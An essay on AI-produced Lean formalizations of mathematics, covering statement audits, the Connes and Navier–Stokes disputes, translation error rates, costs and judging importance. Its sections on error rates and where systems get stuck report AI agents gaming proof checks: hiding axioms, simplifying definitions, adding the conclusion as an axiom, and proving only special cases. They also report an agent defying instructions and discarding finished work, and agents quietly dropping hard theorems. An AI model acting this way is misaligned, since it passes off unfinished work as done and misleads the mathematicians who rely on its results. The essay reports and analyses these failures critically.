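OpenAI's definition of property (T), a strong form of rigidity for groups, shows what an audit involves. Lean sorts its types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes. The usual definition requires a condition to hold for all Hilbert spaces, which are spaces of possibly infinite dimension with lengths and angles. OpenAI's requires it only for those in the group's own universe. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this restriction matters. For a countable group it should be harmless. If the condition fails for some enormous Hilbert space, it also fails for a part of that space generated by countably many vectors, and every space of that size has a copy in the lowest universe. A specialist could settle this in minutes but would first have to notice the restriction.

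In the metadata published with the code, OpenAI gave the review status as "agent-reviewed". The company noze took this to mean that peer review had not yet begun, in its blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The label doesn't rule out that a person had read the statements.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called the group von Neumann algebra, from any group. Different groups often give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a countable ICC group with property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI claimed to have found infinitely many different countable ICC groups with property (T) that all give the same algebra.

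A critic attacked this claim within a day, saying that OpenAI's groups were not ICC. According to Kallel and El Louadi, commentators soon found an apparent error in the critic's own group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-written. Some participants asked language models which side was right.

Kallel and El Louadi take no side. They found that the formal statement does include the ICC condition, with its standard definition, and they say the dispute is about whether OpenAI's lemmas apply to the groups it constructed. They think this kind of mismatch takes the most effort to check, because reading the statement cannot resolve it. But a kernel checks whether each lemma applies where it is used. If the theorem asserts that the groups are ICC and the definition is standard, a lemma that did not apply would have made the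 proof fail. Unless the checkers had a relevant bug, the critic could be right only if something was wrong with the definitions, which are in the 223 lines.

Evidence from outside the formal proof now also favours OpenAI's conclusion. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) presents a different counterexample, found largely by AI systems under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine an abelian group D with a second group H that acts on it. The resulting algebra depends only on how H moves the points of a certain space built from D, so it loses some of D's structure. OpenAI keeps H fixed and changes D, so that one combined group has elements of order four and another has none. Zhou keeps both D and H fixed and changes how H acts on D.

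Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, treats the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI. A second counterexample by another route makes it less likely that OpenAI could prove its theorem only because the conjecture was mistranslated into Lean. But neither work audits the Lean statement, so both are better evidence about the conjecture than about whether OpenAI formalized it correctly.

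### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. It released a paper and a formal proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean proof and finds that they use different arguments.

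Their first example is a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where N is a differential operator, F is a known function that repeats in two directions, and φ is the solution. In the paper, bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives give a bound on the first m derivatives of φ, but the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

The paper splits F into waves of frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4). Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by |k| to the power m, which leaves |k| to the power −3. The sum over all two-dimensional frequencies is then finite, because the terms shrink faster than |k| to the power −2. The Lean proof uses a sum with power −4 and so needs one more derivative, which is always available because F has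 infinitely many.

The other example, a bound on the effect of pressure, differs more. The Lean version has an extra quantity measuring how sharply the velocity varies, and Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean version. When they described their concern to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to look for discrepancies, it identified each mismatch after about three minutes. So AI readers can be useful for finding mismatches even when their approval would not prove that the statements match.

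Such mismatches can arise because an AI system translating a written proof into Lean uses the error messages to revise its version until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards it for keeping to the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a "proof" of this based on the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

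A Lean certificate therefore supports the theorem, provided the theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, but not every lemma in the accompanying paper. Scientific American reported that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof, which is fair for the proof in the Lean files. Someone who wants to reuse the m + 4 estimate still has to check the written argument in the ordinary way. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong.

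OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reports that Anders Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Two proofs would explain the mismatch, but they would also mean that Lean did not check the proof mathematicians have been trying to learn from.

### How hard is faithful translation?

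Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarize as saying faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. For example, a textbook might define n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, set r = 1/(n + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists. If the equation has solutions for every n, then r is undefined and, in their view, a faithful translator should refuse to translate. Lean doesn't enforce this, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translator can use that function, get r = 1 and prove the identity.

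For equations with enough unknowns, no program can always decide whether such an n exists, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). More complicated definitions make the problem harder, without limit.

The theorem assumes a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text, either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and it does not predict how often a translator will fail on the papers people actually write. A careful translator could also state the existence of n as a separate claim to be proved, moving the difficulty from the translation to the proof. Human readers have no general method for deciding such questions either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer them. The regress argument is more relevant to everyday work because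 it applies to the simplest statements as well as to contrived ones.

### Measured error rates

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how faithfully eight AI systems translated 227 university-level statements. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges from different developers accepted it. In a random sample, this criterion agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time, and it mostly erred by rejecting good translations.

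One tool-using agent produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. People then reviewed all the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 23.8% of the statements, which is more than a quarter of those that compiled. Access to Lean's error messages raised the agent's compilation rate the most, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the test of meaning.

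Newer models did much better. The judges rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that had compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only four. That is four in 454 attempts, not counting any errors the judges missed. The reviewers were also AI systems, and one of them, Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own work. Zhang and colleagues had validated the review against human labels, but those labels were for translations by the weaker agent, whose mistakes may have been easier to see.

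*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 303 logic puzzles for which the models had to write their own axioms. When a model wrote the axioms and the proof together, it usually admitted failure rather than force a result. When GPT-5 had to commit to its axioms before proving the conclusion, it added new axioms during the proof in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's errors came in the first stage, when it wrote the axioms, and were harder to catch. In one puzzle it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the AI judge missed the change.

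AI judges can also miss errors of meaning on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements from one of the books had been formalized. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who looked through the formalizations, could not find one without a fatal error.

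### Recording who has read the statement

The need for audits is growing. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean formalizations. A reader of one of these wants to know whether anyone has compared its formal statement with the claim made in words.

Registries could hold that information. In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao announced a registry of Lean-verified mathematics that the Lean FRO and a partner organization, ICARM, had set up. It works somewhat like a preprint server, listing fixed snapshots of code that authors keep elsewhere. Programs such as Comparator can check the proofs, but a registry still has to find people to compare each formal statement with its informal description. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) describes creating an earlier registry, VibeRegistry, which also runs automatic checks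 on outside projects.

Kallel and El Louadi want auditing to become a named job, with credit and if possible pay, and want journals to record who did each audit. They also propose four levels of assurance and place OpenAI's ten results at level 2. The other examples below fit their definitions of the levels.

| Level | What people and programs have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A kernel has accepted the proof | Eric Vergo's 3,000 lines of Lean |
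| 2 | The author has also separated the statement for auditors | OpenAI's ten results |
| 3 | A named expert has audited the statement | Yang–Mills existence |
| 4 | Someone has also argued in print that it matches the claim | The Riemann Hypothesis |

The levels are a useful record of how much scrutiny a statement has received, but they don't guarantee that the scrutiny caught every error. Flyspeck would probably have been rated 4 even with its constant in the wrong place.

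A label for the written proof would help too. Eigner and colleagues' audit scheme uses "proof-changed" for a claim that holds by a different argument from the author's. This seems to describe the Navier–Stokes release. They have tried the scheme on only a small example with two claims, one of which turned out to be true under one reading and false under the other.

Kallel and El Louadi also ask developers to disclose how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve. They want this mainly so that institutions can plan for auditing, but the number also affects how far a reader should trust a formal statement. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 open problems and mistranslates 50 of them. It proves 2% of the correctly translated statements, or 19. Mistranslated statements are often easier, and it proves 40% of those, or 20. More than half of its 39 certified results would then prove the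 wrong theorem, although it translated 95% of the problems correctly. If the same system had solved most of the problems it tried, mistranslations would make up a small share of its results.

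## What does it cost to formalize mathematics?

A journal can ask authors for formal proofs only if they have the time and money to produce them. For most of the past twenty years very few did, because formalizing a single page took an expert days. AI systems have since greatly reduced the time, at prices from about a hundred dollars to hundreds of thousands.

### Two measures of the work

The de Bruijn factor, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. For example, Feit and Thompson's 1963 proof of the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, is 255 pages long. Fifteen people later formalized it in more than 150,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, that is about 3,000 pages, which gives a factor of about 12.

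The factor is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of effort. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) describes formalizing the same 5.5 pages of theorems and proofs twice, first in 3,632 lines of Lean and then in 9,317 lines of another proof assistant, HOL Light. The factor was about 13 for Lean and about 34 for HOL Light, but the Lean version took him 15 days and the HOL Light version 12. He had copied and pasted much of the HOL Light text, and having just done the same job in Lean presumably helped.

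The older measure of effort is person-time per textbook page. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's 2005 estimate of 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook. In 2008 Hales also estimated a week per page, or $150 at an outsourced wage. By 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. At a week per page, a 300-page textbook would take one person about six years.

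The cost of formalizing a research paper is harder to estimate this way. Page 100 of a textbook depends mostly on the 99 pages before it, but a page of a research paper can depend on any published result. If nobody has formalized that background, the author has to do it first.

### From years to weeks

Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003, expecting a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture to take about 20 person-years, and his team finished in 2014. The Liquid Tensor Experiment went faster. In December 2020 the number theorist Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he was not completely sure of the argument. A group led by Johan Commelin checked the most doubtful part in about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022.

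In November 2023 Tao and three co-authors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers whose sums overlap heavily. Tao and a group of volunteers formalized the proof in three weeks. The proof was short and needed relatively little advanced background, and Tao published a plan that split it into small lemmas, so a volunteer could prove one without understanding the rest.

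### How an autoformalization system works

AI systems that formalize mathematics, known as autoformalization systems, now use the same division of labour. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that translated Meta's 26 textbooks. An AI agent first reads each book, lists every definition and theorem, and connects them in a graph of their dependencies. If theorem B uses definition A, work on B has to wait for A.

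Other agents then write the statements in Lean. A common approach is to put "sorry" in place of each proof and fill the gaps later. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports using this method to formalize all 39 sections of a topology textbook, with no gaps left.

To fill a gap, an agent searches the library for useful lemmas, writes a proof and runs Lean. If the proof fails, the error message shows which step Lean rejected and what remains to be proved. The agent then revises that step. After repeated failures, the system splits the theorem into smaller lemmas and adds them to the graph. In Rammal and colleagues' system, another agent records what went wrong so that the next attempt can avoid it.

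Finished proofs go to reviewing agents, then into a queue. The system adds several to the project at once and rebuilds it. If the build fails, it tries smaller batches until it finds the proof responsible.

Planning and feedback greatly increase how much the system can formalize. With 600 million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), the full system formalized 77% of the statements in a short combinatorics textbook. It formalized 57% without the agent that learns from failures, and 51% without the agent that re-examines completed statements.

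Anthropic had a similar experience with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that in its first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, explains that Prove2Me keeps all the statements in one tree linked by Lean proofs. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, so agents can work on thousands of them in parallel without recompiling the whole project each time.

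A much simpler setup can also work. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) ran one coding agent with a proof checker called Megalodon and a file of instructions. Whenever the agent's screen had not changed for a minute, a short script prompted it to reread the instructions and continue. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

### Where the systems get stuck

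Rammal and colleagues found that agents often repeated a failed strategy, which used up tokens. When a theorem needed a lot of missing background, some agents argued that the task was too difficult instead of starting on it. The planning agent became less reliable as its record of the project grew, and it sometimes silently stopped assigning the difficult theorems.

Agents also cheated. They hid axioms deep in the code or replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with a simplified definition, which spoiled every theorem that used it. Stricter reviewing reduced the problem, but the agents found subtler ways to hide axioms. When Urban told his agent to finish one theorem and do nothing else, it began trying tricks that his instructions prohibited. He later told it to follow the usual rules as well, and it completed a 10,000-line proof in about 20 hours. On another occasion, the agent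 threw away 9,000 lines of finished work.

Some failed formalizations look like progress. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that their agent formalized a textbook theorem about matrices of every size as seven separate theorems, for sizes one to seven. All seven proofs were valid, but they did not prove the theorem for every size.

### What the developers report

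The figures in the next table are the developers' own, except the Navier–Stokes figure, which comes from Cook's blog. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier project by some members of Rammal's team.

| Project | Formal output | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook, Urban | 130,000 lines, unfinished | 2 weeks | About $100 |
| Graduate textbook, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* | One book | 1 week | $100,000 |
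| 26 textbooks, Rammal and colleagues | 2,855 of 4,007 statements | About a week per book | 183 billion tokens |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic | 13 million lines | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Lean proof released with a 166-page paper | 17 hours | – |

For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A commenter on Hacker News gave the price of Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the proof's six billion output tokens would cost $300,000, or about $10 for each of its 29,500 theorems. This rough estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, which could add a lot to the bill, but Anthropic presumably pays less to run its own model than it charges customers.

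The same calculation would not work for the 26 textbooks. Their 183 billion tokens come to nearly 400,000 per line of Lean, so most were probably text that the agents read, and developers usually charge less for that than for text a model writes.

In a post, Cook compares OpenAI's 17 hours with 132,800 person-hours and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. The larger number depends on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The comparison is also between hours of human work and elapsed time, during which OpenAI may have been running thousands of processors. A reader of the post put the computing bill at one or two million dollars, without giving a source. If that is right, the saving is closer to tenfold. Finishing in 17 hours is still remarkably fast, which is useful when a referee is waiting.

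*Automatic Textbook Formalization* claims that its $100,000 cost matches or undercuts the price of a team of human experts, but that depends on whom one hires. At Hales's outsourced wage of $150 a page, the same money would pay for more than 600 pages, though it would be hard to find people able to do the work at that wage today. Rammal and colleagues estimate that their system is already cheaper per line than human experts, but they judge its code to be worse. Price per line can also make an AI system look cheaper than it is if the system writes more lines than it needs.

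Projects where people and AI systems share the work are harder to price. Gauss, an AI system from Math Inc., helped formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. EPFL's *AI for Math* describes the formalization as a combination of human effort and autoformalization. Even an exact figure for the cost of running Gauss would leave out the cost of the human work.

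### Failed runs and human help

Anthropic does not say whether its six billion tokens include the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate. Urban's $100 covers half a month of a $200 subscription. It leaves out an earlier month of experiments and his own time, including time spent revising the agent's instructions, which had reached their 14th version.

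The amount of human guidance varies. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". In the Isabelle topology project, about 83% of the interaction was automatic, and people stepped in mainly to correct the agent's bad habits, such as choosing only the easy theorems. Supervision takes much less time than writing proofs, but it requires someone who can tell when an agent is avoiding the hard part.

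### Missing foundations

The cost also depends heavily on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers. Mathlib has about 2.1 million lines of code. According to Rammal and colleagues, it is strong in algebra and category theory but has large gaps in areas such as differential geometry and partial differential equations. The table shows five of the 26 textbooks in their study. The last column shows the total tokens used on each book, including those used on failures, divided by the number of statements the system completed.

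| Textbook | Statements completed | Tokens per completed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 3 million |
| Differential Geometry | 112 of 147 | 17 million |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 34 million |
| Algebraic Topology I | 110 of 171 | 94 million |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 613 million |

A completed statement about Lie groups cost about 180 times as much as one in real analysis. Mathlib's coverage explains only part of such differences, since the book on differential geometry was fairly cheap despite the gaps in Mathlib. A low price can also mean that an agent simplified a definition. AI judges decided which statements counted as complete, and they may have been too lenient, as Jack McCarthy's criticism of the same translations suggests. If so, a faithful statement costs more than these figures imply.

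Meek and colleagues deliberately chose a subject almost absent from Mathlib, numerical methods for differential equations. Their system completed 84 of the 175 statements in a textbook, or 48%. It did worst on the longest chapter, where it reached 35% even when statements with unfinished proofs were counted.

*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes work towards formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The researchers have to recover results from a large and varied literature and make them fit together, whereas a textbook collects the background in one place.

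Whoever builds a field's missing foundations pays for them once, and everyone who later works in the field can use them. That is a good argument for public funding if the code is good enough to reuse.

### Thirteen million lines to maintain

Anthropic's Fermat proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, and much of it is repetition. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how the code compared with human-written Lean. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's answer that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The proof also proves several famous theorems only in the special cases it needs, so other researchers cannot use it for the general versions.

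People had complained about bulky code before this. When Math Inc. released Gauss's formalization of the prime number theorem in September 2025, Matthew Ballard remarked on its "monster proof bodies" in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) and asked how many terabytes of memory better-organized statements would save.

Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has a five-year grant, running to 2029, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, using a more modern route. In that time he aims only to reduce it to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. His team reviews every change and moves the general parts into Mathlib. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof. But he told Anthropic that such AI-written code is now robust enough to build on, since the later layers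 of the proof rest on the earlier ones.

Maintenance is a continuing expense. Lean and Mathlib change often, and a new version can break old proofs. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files, or 19%, needed individual repair. AI agents can do the repairs, but someone has to pay for the work after each upgrade. The owners could instead keep the proof on an old version, where it would still serve as a certificate but would be hard to combine with newer work.

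Rechecking a formal proof is cheaper than producing one. A complete build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory, or about 560 core-hours. If a core-hour costs five cents, the build costs about $28. A university department could easily afford this, although few mathematicians have such a machine. Rechecking mattered here because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements used in the proof were true. Anthropic had to assemble and recompile the whole project before it could say that the theorem followed from Lean's three standard axioms.

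Adding the useful parts to Mathlib would reduce both the repetition and the repairs, but AI systems can write foundations faster than the library can accept them. Its human reviewers are already overloaded. Claude's assessment cites more than 2,600 proposed changes awaiting a decision, and a rule that contributors must understand everything an AI system has written for them.

### Papers that come with their own checked proofs

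Most formalization projects begin after someone else has published a theorem. Bernstein argues that authors should formalize their own results before publication. An author already knows how the proof works and can catch mistakes before others rely on them. Referees can then focus on whether the result is new and interesting.

His evidence is a record of four of his own results, mostly in cryptography, which he formalized himself without using an AI system to write the proofs.

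| Subject | Time to formalize |
|---|---|
| Rearranging data with control bits | 2 weeks |
| Security estimates for lattice cryptography | 3.5 weeks |
| Speed of an algorithm for greatest common divisors | 3.7 weeks |
| Decoding Goppa codes (Lean version) | 2 weeks |

These are calendar periods, and he was also doing other things during them. They add up to about 11 weeks, compared with about a year for everything else in the four papers. Bernstein posted the Goppa codes paper in March 2022 without a formal proof. Five months later, a question from a reader, Hovav Shacham, led him to discover that one of its lemmas was false. He replaced the proof and formalized the new one in 2023.

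Bernstein is one determined author, so his four successes cannot establish how often other mathematicians would find formalization practical. He estimates that for two other recent papers, formalizing the missing background alone would take a few months each. But he had never used a proof assistant before the first of the four projects, and an author starting now would have AI help. Given his figures, it is reasonable to ask for formal proofs in well-covered fields, but not from everyone.

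### Who can afford it

A mathematician working in a field that Mathlib covers well can now formalize a substantial theorem on an ordinary subscription. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude Max plans to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes Theo, a system that proved at least 91.3% of a set of university competition problems in Lean for an average of about $5 each. Theo also formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, but it produced complete proofs without extra axioms for only two.

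A company or a well-funded research group can afford $100,000 to formalize a whole textbook. *Beyond the Library* calls that price prohibitive, and it is for most mathematics departments. Formalizing a proof the size of Fermat's Last Theorem would cost $300,000 or more, which currently requires an AI company or a major grant. Anthropic says that it and other laboratories have expanded their free and discounted access for mathematicians, and that it offers grants for larger projects, including improvements to Mathlib. This helps, but it also gives the companies that produce many of the new proofs a say in which other results get checked.

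## Who decides which verified results matter?

Even if formal proofs took no effort to produce, checking them would not show which theorems are worth reading. For example, apart from 0 and 1, the only whole numbers equal to the sum of the cubes of their digits are 153 (1³ + 5³ + 3³ = 1 + 125 + 27), 370, 371 and 407. A five-digit number is at least 10,000, but the cubes of its digits add up to at most 5 × 729 = 3,645, and the gap is even larger for longer numbers. A computer therefore has to try only the numbers below 10,000, and Lean would accept the resulting proof. In 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy used this fact as an example of a theorem that holds no interest for a mathematician.

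Anyone can produce endlessly more theorems like it by replacing cubes with fourth powers, or base ten with base eleven. Mathlib also allows "junk" theorems such as 1/0 = 0, which holds only because Lean requires every division to have a value. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, cited junk theorems when she told The Indian Express that a Lean proof is not "the final stamp".

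### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) asks what would go wrong if mathematicians aimed only to solve as many open problems as possible. They would collect many false proofs, so they also have to verify proofs. They would then collect correct proofs that nobody understands, so somebody has to explain them. Tao continues this reasoning until he has five stages.

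| Stage | What happens | What Tao expects from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | Already much faster in many cases |
| Verification | Someone checks it | Already much faster in many cases |
| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly | Mixed results so far, likely to improve a lot |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians accept the result and use its ideas | Can screen submissions but not replace referees |
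| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks, in its natural generality and with the right proof | Helps least |

Tao thinks AI could make exposition too smooth, with every step looking equally easy, so that a text is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. When a human author apologizes for a step or proves a lemma with unusual care, readers learn where the difficulty lies. Tao came to understand how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers.

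He believes that authors and their tools cannot speed up digestion by themselves, because digestion consists of other people coming to accept a result. His argument is convincing for digestion but weaker for canonicalization, since an AI system might well find the most natural version of a theorem or a better proof of it. Mathematicians would still need time to agree to teach that version, but they would have less work to do first.

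In the past, solving a hard problem usually also produced a new technique that others then taught to students, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, and Tao expects this to happen now that AI companies have commercial reasons to target the number of solved problems. He foresees an era of "proof abundance", with a queue after every stage.

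### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point far enough from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points at distance 1. Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, but the gain grows very slowly. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

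In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system, the Gaussian integers, and he increased the number of pairs by using more and more primes within it. The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and uses a sequence of ever larger number systems. This gives arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε > 0.

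*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives a shorter version of the proof. OpenAI had shown the result to the paper's nine authors beforehand. Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas.

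Thomas Bloom asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected, but it did not supply the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

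*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) reports that a Lean formalization followed about a month later, so the experts had settled both the correctness and the importance of the result before any proof assistant checked it. Few results will get this much attention from experts. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought people might have been less willing to check the details if the digested proof had been a bit longer. The problem was also famous. Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month earlier.

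### Solutions that nobody has vouched for

Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Erdős left behind. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the site. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. A Lean proof would not have exposed the mistake, because it does not show whether somebody has proved the theorem before.

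AI systems have since produced new proofs too. Tao says that databases such as Bloom's contain dozens of AI-generated submissions and that many are probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has offered to check and vouch for the proof, and several submitters say they are not qualified to do so. Bloom considers the problems that AI had solved before May 2026 much easier than the unit distance problem. Some of Erdős's problems have occupied specialists for decades, while others of the same age have stayed open because few people tried them.

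Solving a minor problem can still be useful. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) describe a system they built that searches papers for open questions about Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, and tries to answer them. They argue that this helps to tidy the literature, even when the answer follows from known results. But for their five main theorems, they used problems that mathematicians had chosen as worthwhile, and they checked and edited the proofs themselves. A correct solution can stay in a database indefinitely if nobody is willing to do that work.

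### 722 manuscripts in one release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI therefore made the first decision about which results mattered. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

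The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Of the 719 top-line results that remained, 300 had Lean proofs, according to The Indian Express. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the results were formalized. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about serious errors in the rest.

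Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

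Opinions of the papers varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had opened "a new era". The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

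If each of the 372 families needed nine specialists for three days, roughly in line with the unit distance paper, the total would be 10,044 working days, or about 46 years of work for one person. The world's mathematicians could manage this once, if the right nine people were available for each family, but not every month.

Some results also lose importance while they wait. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. In October this would have been a major advance, because nobody had proved anything so strong. But the Riemann Hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, was established in November, and the manuscript's result follows immediately from it. The method may still be interesting, but somebody has to read the paper to find out.

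### Can a program recognize importance?

A program can easily check whether someone asked a question before it was answered. If a public list has contained the formal statement since 2020, the program can match a new proof to it and calculate how long the statement had been listed. An old question is evidence that somebody wanted the answer. A prize is further evidence. For example, Erdős offered $300 for the unit distance problem in 1982 and $500 by 1995.

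But a producer could solve a thousand questions privately, publish the questions and reveal the answers later. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions answered in October, and suggest that the model posed them. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. Counting only questions from people unconnected with the solver would help prevent the problem. New theories and definitions would still score badly, because nobody had asked for them.

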